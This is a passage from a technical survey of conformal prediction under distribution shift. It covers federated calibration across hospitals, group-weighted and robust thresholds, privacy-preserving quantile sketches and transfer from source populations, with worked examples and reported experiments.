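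The assumption doesn't require the populations to resemble each other or to be independent, so some patients may attend two of the hospitals. Unlike hierarchical exchangeability, it does not treat whole populations as exchangeable.

With N calibration scores from K populations, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + K)⌉-th smallest score. The ordinary rule has N + 1 in place of N + K, so there is now one placeholder for each population. If no scores tie and the test shares are λ_k = (n_k + 1)/(N + K), then

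1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + K/(N + K).

With five hospitals, 100 cases from each and a 90% target, the threshold is the 455th smallest of the 500 scores, compared with the 451st under the ordinary rule. Coverage is then between 90% and 91%. A 90% interval is finite only if there are at least nine cases per population on average.

To derive the lower limit on coverage, let r be the rank of the threshold and suppose the new case comes from population k. The set covers the new case if its score is among the r smallest of all N + 1 scores. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the n_k + 1 cases from k, the probability of this is the expected number of scores from k among the r smallest, divided by n_k + 1. The number of such scores is at least m_k, the number of calibration scores from k at or below the threshold, because the new score can push another score from k out of the r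 smallest only by taking its place. Multiplying by λ_k cancels the n_k + 1 and leaves at least the expected value of m_k/(N + K). The m_k add up to r, so coverage is at least r/(N + K), which is at least 1 − α.

The cancellation needs the shares to be proportional to n_k + 1. With 500 cases each from A and B, the threshold is again about 3.85, whatever the shares in the test data. Lu and colleagues also give a version for any known shares. It gives each case from population k a weight of λ_k/(n_k + 1) and puts the remaining weight at infinity. This is group-weighted conformal prediction with placeholders, and it guarantees the full 1 − α coverage. With 500 cases in each population, the placeholders have 0.2% of the weight.

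### Tests on divided image collections

Lu and colleagues divided several image collections among simulated organisations, in most cases giving each organisation only some of the classes. For example, each of 20 organisations held five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. They then compared models trained on pooled data with two kinds of federated model. Federated averaging (FedAvg) repeatedly averages the organisations' models, and TCT adds a second stage that is less sensitive to differences between organisations. The table gives the average number of classes in the prediction set for a 90% coverage target. Actual coverage was 90% or 91% throughout.

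| Images | Classes | Pooled training | TCT | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 17.3 |
| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions, divided by disease type) | 114 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 24.9 |

Differences between the organisations therefore made the sets larger by making the model worse, and a better training method recovered most of the loss in the first three collections. The coverage figures are weaker evidence because Lu and colleagues split the calibration and test data at random. The proportions were the same in both, so ordinary conformal prediction on the pooled scores would also have been valid. When they calibrated on a single organisation's data, coverage was right for that organisation but not for all of them together.

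### Finding the threshold without sharing scores

The server needs a quantile of scores that it may not be allowed to collect. Averaging the organisations' own thresholds does not generally give that quantile. For A and B, the average is (1.64 + 4.93)/2 ≈ 3.29, which covers only 86% of an equal mixture.

Lu and colleagues instead ask each organisation for a sketch of its scores, a short summary from which the server can compute approximate quantiles. Their preferred sketch, the T-Digest, sorts the scores into clusters and keeps only the mean and weight of each cluster. Clusters near the extremes are small, because high quantiles need the most precision. The server can merge sketches from different organisations. If the sketch's error in the threshold's rank is at most a fraction ε of the scores, the guaranteed coverage falls by about ε. On the skin images, the T-Digest gave nearly the same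 coverage as the exact calculation, while averaging the organisations' quantiles gave the wrong coverage at lower targets.

Organisations can calibrate prediction sets together by each sending a single number. In *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2023), each of m organisations sends the ℓ-th smallest of its n scores, and the server uses the k-th smallest of these m numbers as the threshold. If all the scores are i.i.d. and continuous, the coverage depends only on m, n, ℓ and k, so the server can choose in advance the ℓ and k that give the lowest coverage that is still at least 1 − α. For example, if three hospitals have nine scores each and the target is 90%, each hospital sends its largest score and the server uses the middle one. Coverage is then 91.4%, slightly closer to the target than the 92.9% from ordinary conformal prediction on all 27 scores.

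Humbert and colleagues tested the method on five real data sets, with a 90% coverage target and 20 random splits of each. Coverage and interval length were close to those from pooled calibration, while averaging the quantiles gave higher coverage and longer intervals on every data set. Averaging makes intervals too long when the organisations are alike but have few cases each, or when there are outliers, and too short in the example of A and B.

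Humbert and colleagues' guarantee requires the organisations to be alike. If two of the three hospitals are like A and the third is like B, the middle of the three reported errors usually comes from a hospital like A and is far too small for B. The paper bounds the loss of coverage in such cases by a distance between two distributions of the number of organisations whose reported score is below the new one, but a user can't calculate this bound without knowing the score distributions.

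### What the summaries reveal

Keeping the records on site does not formally guarantee privacy, because a quantile or a sketch still depends on individual patients. Differential privacy provides this guarantee by requiring that changing one record changes the probability of any message by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

In the private version by Humbert and colleagues, each organisation divides the range of scores into B bins and reports a randomly chosen bin, with bins near the requested quantile the most likely. To make up for reports that are too low, the server asks for a score

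(2/ε) · log(B / (1 − (1 − γα)^(1/m)))

places higher, rounded up, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the server chooses. This restores the guarantee of 1 − α for i.i.d. scores. With ten organisations, 100 bins, ε = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the correction is 24 places. An organisation with 100 scores cannot supply it, since its 90% quantile is already about the 91st. The correction does not grow with the number of scores, so it matters little for an organisation with several thousand.

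### Using the whole network to predict for one member

A hospital with few patients of its own may want prediction sets that are valid for its patients alone. Its share of the target population is then 100%, so group weighting would discard the other hospitals' data. To use that data, the hospital has to assume more about how the populations differ. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (Plassier, Makni and colleagues, 2023) assumes label shift, meaning that hospitals differ only in how common each answer is. If flu is three times as common at this hospital as in the whole network, a flu case anywhere in the network gets a weight of 3.

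The exact weights require a sum over all N! orderings of the calibration cases, because each hospital contributes a fixed number and the pooled cases are not independent draws from one mixture. Plassier and colleagues avoid this sum by randomly selecting about half of the cases so that they behave almost like independent draws. For 100 hospitals with 200 cases each and a largest weight of 3, their theorem puts coverage within about 4.3 percentage points of the target. The hospitals can estimate the weights by counting the answers in their training data, which adds another error term. The quantile calculation is also differentially private. In experiments on simulated data and images, the method gave valid sets and did better than standard approaches. *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity*, by Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2023), extends such personalised sets to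 more general differences between members of a network.

### Groups that cut across the network

Some groups of patients, such as the elderly, are spread over all the hospitals. *FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) limits the gap in coverage between such groups, without setting a coverage target for each. It takes a favourable answer, such as a loan approval, and compares how often each group's prediction sets include it among people for whom it is the correct answer. Each organisation reports how many such people it has in each group and how many of their scores are below a trial threshold. The server uses these counts to compute bounds on each group's coverage, then searches for the lowest threshold at which the largest possible gap is no more than the allowed gap, c.

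The search never goes below the federated threshold, so the original guarantee still holds. Every group needs at least 2K/c cases with the favourable answer across the network. Otherwise, the only solution is to include that answer in every set. With ten hospitals (K = 10) and a permitted gap of five percentage points (c = 0.05), the minimum is 400 cases per group. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the method kept the gap within the chosen limit on several data sets.

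Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026), in *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, aim for the target coverage in every group, even when groups overlap. They replace the single threshold with a quantile regression on group membership that gives each case from population k a weight of q_k/(n_k + 1). To avoid collecting all the scores, they divide patients by their exact combination of groups, such as "over 65 and diabetic", and each organisation sends one T-Digest sketch per combination. Separate sketches for each group would count a patient in two groups twice. The sketches lower the coverage guarantee for each group by at most sin(π/δ), where δ controls the detail of the sketch. This limit is 12.5 percentage points for δ = 25 and 1.3 for δ = 250.

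Wen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among five organisations with two classes each, used 5,000 calibration images, and defined four overlapping groups by the model's predicted class. The table shows coverage for a 90% target, averaged over 50 repetitions.

| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One federated threshold | 88.0% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 93.6% |
| Group thresholds, δ = 25 | 89.6% | 88.7% | 91.9% | 93.1% |
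| Group thresholds, δ = 250 | 90.3% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.6% |

The sketch with δ = 250 removed nearly all of the unevenness and was about 20 times as fast as the exact calculation on pooled scores. The coarser sketch, with δ = 25, was 34 times as fast but did worse, and its overall coverage on the colon tissue images fell to 87.6%. Its coverage losses were still well below the theoretical limit of 12.5 points. The method has no formal privacy guarantee, since the sketches reveal how many patients each hospital has in each combination of groups and roughly how their scores are distributed.

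### The weight of one calibration case

All these rules, apart from the quantile of quantiles and the group thresholds, take a 1 − α quantile of weighted scores. They differ in the weight they give each case and the weight they put at infinity. Suppose 900 calibration cases come from A and 100 from B, while 20% of new cases come from A and 80% from B. The thresholds and coverage figures are approximate and ignore chance variation in the calibration data. Plain pooling and the standard federated rule fail here because both assume that new cases come mostly from A. With only two populations, the hierarchical interval is again infinite.

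| Method | Weight of a case from population k | Weight at infinity | Case from A, case from B | 90% threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 1/(N + 1) | 1/(N + 1) | 0.10%, 0.10% | 1.9 | 58% |
| Hierarchical | 1/((K + 1)n_k) | 1/(K + 1) | 0.04%, 0.33% | infinite | 100% |
| Federated, shares proportional to n_k + 1 | 1/(N + K) | K/(N + K) | 0.10%, 0.10% | 1.9 | 58% |
| Federated, any known shares | q_k/(n_k + 1) | Σ q_k/(n_k + 1) | 0.02%, 0.79% | 4.7 | 91% |
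| Group-weighted | q_k/n_k | none | 0.02%, 0.80% | 4.6 | 90% |

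## When the test population or the size of the shift is unknown

Calculating the group-weighted threshold requires the share of test cases from each population, which is often unknown. A patient's record may arrive without the hospital's name, or the mix of hospitals may change from month to month. The patient may also come from an unlisted hospital that differs from the others by an unknown amount. Some researchers report one set that is valid for every listed population, some calculate how much a mismatch can reduce coverage, and some widen the sets until they keep their coverage under any shift up to a chosen size.

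### Keeping the largest p-value

Yang and Jin aim for uniform coverage, which means at least 90% in every listed population with a single set. Their method tests each candidate answer against each population:

1. Fit a score for each population, or one score for all of them, on training data. Compute the scores of each population's calibration cases.
2. For a candidate answer y and population k, compute the conformal p-value, the share of scores at least as large as that of y, using only y's own score and the calibration scores from k.
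3. Take the largest of these p-values over the populations.
4. Report every answer whose largest p-value is above α.

The method therefore drops an answer only if it would be unusual in every population.

Suppose a clinic has nine calibration patients from each of two hospitals and wants 80% coverage, so α = 0.2. The errors in mmHg are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 19 in one hospital and 4, 7, 10, 12, 15, 17, 21, 26 and 33 in the other. The model predicts 132 for a new patient, so a pressure of 150 has a score of 18. The p-value for 150 is 2/10 = 0.2 in the hospital with the smaller errors, which is not above α. In the other hospital it is 4/10 = 0.4, which is above α, so 150 stays in the set. Calibrating on each hospital separately would give intervals of ±14 and ±26, and the combined interval is ±26.

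The largest p-value is above α exactly when at least one of them is, so the combined set is the union of the separate sets. If the new case comes from population k, then k's own set contains the answer with probability at least 1 − α, and so does the union, because it contains k's set. Since this holds for every k, the union also has coverage of at least 1 − α for any mixture of the listed populations. α needs no correction for the number of populations, because the union misses the answer only if every test rejects it, including the test against the correct population.

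In the example of A and B, the union is B's own interval, with its threshold of 4.93.

One small population can make the union useless. A hospital with fewer than nine calibration cases has an infinite 90% interval, so the union is infinite for patients at the large hospitals too. Chance also widens the union when there are many populations. If ten hospitals are identical and each has 100 calibration cases, their thresholds still differ a little and the union uses the largest, so coverage is typically about 94% instead of 90%.

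### A score learned from all the populations

The union of the populations' separate intervals can be larger than necessary when their answers are centered at different values. Suppose that, for patients with given features, the answers follow N(0,1) in one population and N(1,1) in another. The separate 90% intervals run from −1.64 to 1.64 and from −0.64 to 2.64. Their union is 4.29 long and covers 94.6% of each population. The interval from −1.34 to 2.34 is 3.68 long and covers 90% of each.

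Yang and Jin work out the smallest set that covers at least 1 − α of every population at given features x. Let f_k(y | x) be the density of the answers in population k. Apart from ties, the smallest set contains the answers y for which

Σ λ_k(x) f_k(y | x) > 1.

The weight λ_k(x) determines how much extra length a gain in coverage of population k justifies. Adding a short stretch of answers makes the set longer and raises its coverage in each population. The stretch belongs in the set if the coverage gains, each multiplied by its population's weight, add up to more than the added length. The weight is zero wherever a population gets more than 90% coverage anyway, as A does when the set covers 90% of B.

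In practice, the method estimates the densities and their multipliers from training data, and uses the negative of the estimated weighted sum as the score for every population. It then computes the p-values and keeps the largest, as before. Because the calibration data still set the thresholds, poor estimates make the sets larger but do not reduce coverage. If the estimates converge to the true values, the sets approach the smallest possible ones.

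Yang and Jin compared this learned score with the plain union of standard sets in simulations with three populations, ten features and a 90% target, averaging over 100 runs. Both methods covered at least 90% in the worst-covered population, but the learned score's coverage was much closer to 90%. When the answers depended linearly on the features, its sets were about 34% smaller in a six-class task and its intervals about 22% shorter in a regression task.

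They also tested three real data sets, again with a 90% target and 100 random splits:

- Satellite images from six world regions, with 62 classes of buildings and land use. Sets calibrated on a region with plenty of data, such as the Americas, covered far too few cases in other regions.
- Satellite images labelled with a wealth index, from urban and rural areas. Coverage fell to about 60% when the calibration data came from the wrong kind of area.
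- A US survey of medical expenditure, with white and non-white respondents as the two populations. The task was to predict how much health care a person uses.

In all three, the learned score gave worst-case coverage close to 90% and smaller sets than the plain union. Some of its sets were also smaller than those calibrated for a single population. This must come from a better score, which uses training data from every population, because the best set for several populations is never smaller than the best set for one of them.

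For regression, the learned score can produce a prediction set made of several separate intervals, which a program has to find by searching a grid of candidate answers. The guarantee does not cover a hospital outside the list.

### How much coverage a mismatch can cost

A user can also keep a threshold based on data from imperfectly matched populations and ask how bad the result can be. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the user gives each calibration case a weight w_i between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases more likely to resemble the new one. The placeholder at infinity has weight 1, and the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the weighted scores after dividing all weights by their total. The user must fix the weights without looking at the calibration answers, for instance from the name of the hospital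 or the date of the visit, whereas likelihood-ratio weights are a function of each case's features.

The guarantee uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the absolute errors in A and B it is 0.48, because 88% of the errors in A but 40% of those in B are below 1.57.

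Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores, with the new one last, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new score and the i-th score have traded places. Then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i · TV(S, Sⁱ),

where w̃_i = w_i/(1 + w₁ + … + w_n) and TV is the total variation distance. This holds for any joint distribution of the cases. The proof follows the ordinary rank argument with one extra term:

1. Call a score strange if it lies above the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 scores. The strange scores never have more than a share α of the total weight.
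2. Pick a position K at random, with probability w̃_i for each old case and the remaining probability for the new case. Let the new score and the K-th score trade places.
3. If the prediction set misses the new case, the score now in position K is strange. This step uses the rule that no case weighs more than the placeholder.
4. The probability that the score in position i is strange after a trade with i is at most TV(S, Sⁱ) higher than in the original list. Averaging over K gives at most α plus the weighted sum of the distances.

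If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero, so any fixed weights guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α. If no scores tie, coverage is also at most 1 − α plus the same sum plus the placeholder's share of the weight.

A trade changes two positions in the list. Barber and colleagues show that for independent cases, TV(S, Sⁱ) is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the two traded scores. Suppose the new case comes from B, and the calibration data contain 500 cases from A and 500 from a nearer population whose errors are 10% smaller than B's. The distance to B is 0.48 for A and 0.05 for the nearer population, so TV(S, Sⁱ) is at most 0.73 for trades with A's cases and 0.10 for trades with the nearer population's. The table shows the effect of lowering the weight of A's cases when the target coverage is 90%.

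| Weight of each case from A | Threshold | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 48% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 74% | 85% |
| 0 | 4.4 | 80% | 86% |

Every case from the nearer population has a weight of 1. Discarding A gives the best coverage here because 500 similar cases are enough. With only five cases from the nearer population, the interval would be infinite unless A had some weight.

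The bound is pessimistic in this example, partly because it allows for dependence between cases. If the cases are independent, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. The group-weighted guarantee then makes the threshold nearly valid for a mixture of the calibration populations in the chosen proportions. Moving from that mixture to the test population lowers coverage by at most the distance between them. For the last row, this guarantees about 85% coverage.

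The bound can be uninformative for clustered data. In the earlier example of five patients, each with 20 readings that all have the same error, trading the test reading with any calibration reading produces a list that could not otherwise occur. The distance is therefore 1 and the guaranteed coverage is zero, although the actual coverage is 83%.

In other cases the bound on the loss of coverage is small. Suppose the records come alternately from two hospitals, and 49% of patients have high blood pressure in one and 51% in the other. With enough data, a test would almost certainly reject exchangeability. But the distance between the two hospitals' distributions is only 0.02, so ordinary conformal prediction loses at most 4 percentage points of coverage. Differences between populations that do not affect the scores do not reduce coverage at all.

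Dobriban and Yu extend the bound to the other symmetries their method covers, such as rotations, and recover the result for reordering as a special case.

### The distances are unknown

A user who lacks labelled cases from the test population cannot compute the distances, and so cannot state the coverage. Barber and colleagues concede that the result is meaningless if the sum is very large, but argue that choosing good weights takes only rough knowledge, such as a belief that recent cases resemble the new one more than old cases do. That is a fair defence of the weights, but such rough knowledge is not enough to calculate the guaranteed coverage.

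The method's value is therefore mostly practical, and Barber and colleagues tested it on the 2020 US presidential election. They predicted each county's relative change in Democratic votes since 2016 from features such as age, income and education. The training data were the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone, which report early, and the test data were the other 1,957. They gave more weight to counties that had resembled the test county in 2016, and set the weights so that the training data counted as about 100 cases. The table gives coverage for a 90% target.

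| Model | No weights | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Quantile regression | 78.2% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

The models in the last column also gave more weight to similar counties during fitting. This breaks the symmetry that full conformal prediction requires, so the method swaps the roles of the new case and one randomly chosen old case before the fit to repair it. Weighting recovered about half of the lost coverage or a little more. Coverage still fell short by six points or more, as expected, because weights can only favour the most similar eastern counties, and these may still vote differently from western ones.

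In another of their experiments, on Australian electricity data that drift over time, weights that decay with the age of the data raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the intervals only 7% longer. After a random shuffle, which removes the drift, the weights made the intervals only 2% longer.

### Sets that survive any shift of a chosen size

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the test distribution is within a radius ρ, chosen by the user, of the calibration distribution. The method finds the smallest threshold that covers 1 − α of the cases under every such test distribution. It measures distance with an f-divergence, which averages a function f of the likelihood ratio over the calibration distribution. A common choice is f(t) = ½(t − 1)², which gives the chi-squared divergence, half the average squared difference between the ratio and 1. The divergence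 between two distributions of scores is never larger than the divergence between the distributions of cases they come from, so a limit on the shift in the cases also limits the shift in the scores.

Finding the worst case among infinitely many distributions turns out to be easy:

1. Consider a threshold that covers a share β of the calibration population. A shift does harm only by moving probability from below the threshold to above it.
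2. Among the distributions with a share z below the threshold, the closest one to the calibration distribution changes nothing else. It keeps the relative frequencies on each side. Its distance is β · f(z/β) + (1 − β) · f((1 − z)/(1 − β)).
3. Let g(β) be the smallest z for which this distance is at most ρ. This is the worst possible coverage at that threshold.
4. Choose β so that g(β) = 1 − α, and use the β quantile of the calibration scores in place of the 1 − α quantile.

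For the chi-squared divergence, g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)), or zero if this is negative. The table gives results for a 90% target. The last column assumes normal errors, and heavier tails would make its values larger.

| Radius ρ | Quantile of the calibration scores | Calibration cases for a finite interval | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 | none |
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 15 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 97.3% | 36 | 34% |
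| 0.5 | 99.2% | 118 | 60% |

With the usual correction for sample size, coverage is at least 1 − α if the true shift is no larger than ρ. If the true distance ρ* is larger than ρ, the guarantee falls to about g evaluated at ρ* and the chosen β, so a radius slightly too small loses only a little coverage.

The total variation distance gives an even simpler rule. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning for robots and other agents, notes that the worst coverage is β − r for a total variation radius r, or zero if this is negative. The user therefore takes the 1 − α + r quantile, which is the 95% quantile for a 90% target and r = 0.05. With the same target, the interval is infinite if r is 0.1 or more, because at least a tenth of the cases could have errors of any size.

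Sets defined by a divergence radius suit modest shifts. If a user calibrates on A alone, no chi-squared radius is large enough to include B, because large errors are so much more common in B that the squared density ratio of B to A has an infinite average under A. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, with f(t) = t log t, is finite, at 2.9, but a radius that large requires a threshold that only about one in 10¹⁴ cases from A exceeds.

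### Choosing the radius

We cannot calculate the right radius directly from the calibration data because the shift has not happened yet. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating it from the variation already in the data, because future cases may differ from the current ones about as much as large subgroups of the current cases differ from the whole.

One of their procedures draws many random combinations of the features, such as age plus half of body weight. For each combination, it considers groups of cases whose values lie between two limits and that make up at least a given share of the data, such as a third, and finds the group with the lowest coverage. It then raises the threshold until this worst group reaches 90% coverage for most of the combinations, and reports the radius that corresponds to this threshold. A faster procedure uses linear regression on half of the data to find one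 combination that predicts large scores, then sets the threshold on the other half.

Cauchois and colleagues call the methodology well motivated but heuristic. Its prediction sets have approximately the right coverage for most shifts towards such subgroups. For any other shift, protection depends on whether the shift falls within the estimated radius.

The groups could also be the populations themselves. With equal numbers from A and B, the lowest threshold that covers 90% of each is again 4.93, the threshold from the largest p-value. This threshold corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 0.026, but B's distance from the pool is 0.154. A radius can therefore be large enough to ensure coverage for a population that lies outside it, because coverage depends only on the share of the population's scores above the threshold.

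Cauchois and colleagues tested such a radius on a shift that nobody designed. Other researchers had collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures, and models still did worse on them. Over 20 random splits, Cauchois and colleagues calibrated on the original images and tested on the new ones. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% on the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and 80% on the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage under all three methods tried for estimating the radius, and were not much larger.

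They also artificially shifted the features of nine standard regression data sets. A fixed radius raised average coverage above the 95% target on several sets where ordinary conformal prediction fell short. That radius was close to the median size of the shifts in the experiment, a value a user would not know. On most of the remaining data sets, the shifts were larger than the radius.

### Shifts that move every score a little

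An f-divergence with a finite radius cannot allow for outcomes that never occur in the calibration population, but a small change in measurement can produce them, as when a clinic buys a new monitor that reads slightly higher than the old one. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance with two parameters, which lets every score move by up to ε and a share ρ of the cases change without limit. The threshold is then the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores, plus ε.

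The rule works because, if an old score is at or below a threshold q, its shifted counterpart is at or below q + ε, except in a share ρ of cases. A threshold that covers 1 − α + ρ of the old scores therefore covers at least 1 − α of the new ones once ε is added to it. The largest of the clinic's nineteen calibration errors were 15, 16, 18, 19 and 41 mmHg. For 80% coverage, the ordinary threshold is the sixteenth smallest error, 16. If the new monitor may change a reading by 2 mmHg and 5% of patients may differ in any way, the threshold is the seventeenth smallest error plus 2, or 20. For 90% coverage, the same allowance raises the threshold from 19 to 43, because the threshold is now the largest error, 41, plus 2.

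Users can often estimate ε from what they know about the equipment, so it is easier to choose than a chi-squared radius. The share ρ is as hard to choose as any other radius, and the interval again becomes infinite once ρ reaches α.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses a radius that allows for the limited size of the sample, not for a change of population. It studies sets that add a constant, like ε above, to the quantile, whereas conformal prediction moves to a higher quantile. It chooses the constant so that the allowed distributions include the true one with high probability, assuming that the density has a known lower limit on a known range.

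Bounds on coverage at individual feature values are harder still to use. In *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) bound the average loss of such coverage in terms of the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound is meant for test populations that are random mixtures of several sources. But its final form contains a constant term that remains when there is no shift. For absolute errors like those in A, this term alone is 32 percentage points. The bound is more useful as motivation for their method, which trains a neural network to map test cases onto the calibration distribution and then maps the prediction sets back. The method improved coverage at individual feature values on nine data sets.

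### What each approach costs when the new case comes from B

Suppose the calibration data are a large pool, half from A and half from B, and the new case comes from B, but the user doesn't know this. The table compares the approaches for a 90% target.

| Approach | Threshold | Guaranteed coverage in B | Actual coverage in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 3.85 | 53% | 80% |
| Largest p-value | 4.93 | 90% | 90% |
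| Chi-squared radius 0.01 | 4.5 | 80% | 87% |
| Chi-squared radius 0.154 | 6.1 | 90% | 96% |
| Total variation radius 0.24 | infinite | 90% | 100% |

Equal weights can be used without knowing the test population or the size of the shift, but calculating the 53% guarantee requires knowing the distance between A and B. Using the largest p-value requires knowing the population of every calibration case, having enough cases from each population, and being confident that the new case comes from one of the listed populations, but it gives the shortest interval that covers 90% of B.

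The robust sets require only a radius, and their guarantee also covers an unlisted population within that radius. The radii of 0.154 and 0.24 are B's actual distances from the pool, so even a user who guesses the size of the shift exactly gets a longer interval without a list. The interval for 0.154 is 24% longer than B's own, because the threshold must hold for the worst distribution at that distance, and B is not the worst. The largest p-value is therefore the better choice when the calibration data record the population of each case and the list is complete. For an unlisted hospital, only a radius offers a guarantee, and how far to trust it depends on the reason for choosing that radius.

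### Labelled cases make the radius unnecessary

A user with a modest number of labelled cases from the test population can calibrate on them directly, without guessing the size of the shift. But an outdated model may be reliable for some of the new cases and poor for others, so the prediction sets have good coverage on average but poor coverage on the hard cases.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, handle an unknown shift without retraining the old model. They use part of the new labelled data to train a small audit model, which predicts whether each of the old model's answers is right. With two classes, they assign the predicted probability that the old model is right to the class it chose, and the other class gets the rest. They calibrate the prediction sets on the remaining labelled cases in the usual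 way, which guarantees average coverage even if the audit model is poor. A variant calibrates separately for cases that the audit model rates as reliable or unreliable. In experiments on simulated and real data, the approach covered difficult cases substantially better than existing methods, with some trade-off against set size.

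## Transferring calibration from source populations to a target

A hospital with 30 labelled patients can calibrate on them alone, but its threshold for 90% coverage is then the 28th smallest of 30 scores, which varies a lot from sample to sample. A hospital with no labelled patients has nothing to calibrate on. Both may have thousands of labelled patients from other hospitals, the source populations, which can be used to improve the score or help set the threshold. A poor score makes the prediction sets larger, while a poor threshold can lower coverage without any visible sign. The threshold has to depend more on the sources when the target hospital has fewer labelled patients.

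### Scores from the sources, a threshold from the test population

With enough labelled cases from the test population, the user can fit the model on the sources and calibrate only on those cases. Split conformal prediction allows this because its training data can come from anywhere. In *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2024) also give the fitting algorithm the features of the calibration cases and the new cases. A transfer learning algorithm, which adapts a model from one population to another, can then compare features between the source and test populations.

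Using calibration cases in the fit normally breaks the proof, but the proof holds here because the algorithm receives the features of the calibration and new cases as one unordered collection, without any labels. Swapping a calibration case with a new case therefore leaves the model unchanged. The scores depend on each other, but they are exchangeable, so coverage is at least 1 − α.

Gazin and colleagues simulated 5,000 source cases, 75 labelled calibration cases and 75 new ones. The same hidden quantity w determined the answer in both populations, but the recorded feature was w in the source population and 0.6w + w²/25 in the test population, as if the two had been measured with different instruments. They compared three models: one fitted on the source cases without adaptation, one fitted on half of the 75 calibration cases, and one that used optimal transport to match the two populations.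 All three had the right coverage, and the adapted model gave much more accurate intervals.

If the adaptation fails, the model makes large errors on the calibration cases too, so the threshold rises and coverage stays at 90%. The user can see the failure because the intervals are wider. The only practical burden is refitting the model for each new batch of patients, because their features have to be in the collection.

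Gazin and colleagues also derive how many cases in a batch the intervals will miss. With 75 calibration cases, 75 new cases and a 90% target, the intervals miss about 7 new cases on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A user who wants to choose α after seeing the data can use a bound that holds for every α at once. The bound is weak at these sample sizes, since it allows the share of missed cases to exceed α by up to 20 percentage points with probability 80%.

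### Steadying a threshold based on thirty cases

Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, address the variation between calibration samples directly. They measure it by the variance of the average set size, and reduce it with labelled source data and a large number of unlabelled test cases:

1. On the source data, fit a model of how the scores are distributed for given features.
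2. Average this model over the unlabelled test cases. The result is a predicted distribution of scores in the test population.
3. Adjust the model so that the prediction comes close to the distribution of the few labelled scores, with a penalty for moving away from the source version.
4. Take the threshold from the adjusted prediction.

A larger penalty makes the method rely more on the source. This is justified if scores depend on the features in a similar way in both populations, and a selection rule limits the damage if they do not. The rule chooses the largest penalty that keeps the threshold between two quantiles of the labelled scores, for instance the 88% and 92% quantiles for a 90% target. By their theorem, coverage with 30 labelled cases lies between 88% and about 95%. The proof assumes only that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable. If the source is misleading, the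 rule tends to choose a small penalty, which the user can see, and the result is close to ordinary calibration.

In a simulation with 30 labelled and 500 unlabelled cases, the rule reduced the standard deviation of the average interval length from 1.12 to 0.88. The intervals were about 5.3 long, with 91% coverage. On protein structure data, the reduction was much smaller, from 0.53 to 0.49. The best penalty chosen in hindsight would have lowered the standard deviation to 0.37. Much of the possible gain therefore depends on knowing how far to trust the source.

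### Same ranking, different probabilities

The relationship between features and labels sometimes differs between populations. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) allows this in classification as long as the ranking of cases by class probability stays the same. If a smoker is more likely than a non-smoker to have a disease in the source population, the same must be true in the test population, although both probabilities may change. The source classifier then still ranks the test cases correctly, and only the threshold has to change.

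The method calibrates each class separately on labelled cases from both populations. Its weights depend on how much more common a case's features are among test cases of that class than among source cases. An exact calculation sums over all the ways of assigning the cases to the two populations. Wang and Qiao make this feasible with Newton's identities, a classical recursion for sums of products.

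With known weights, the method has 90% coverage in each class. The argument for coverage uses only the weights, so a false ranking assumption makes the prediction sets larger but does not reduce coverage. Wrong weights do reduce coverage, and the user has to estimate them from the few labelled test cases, which are also the only data that can reveal the error. Wang and Qiao leave methods for checking the ranking assumption to future work.

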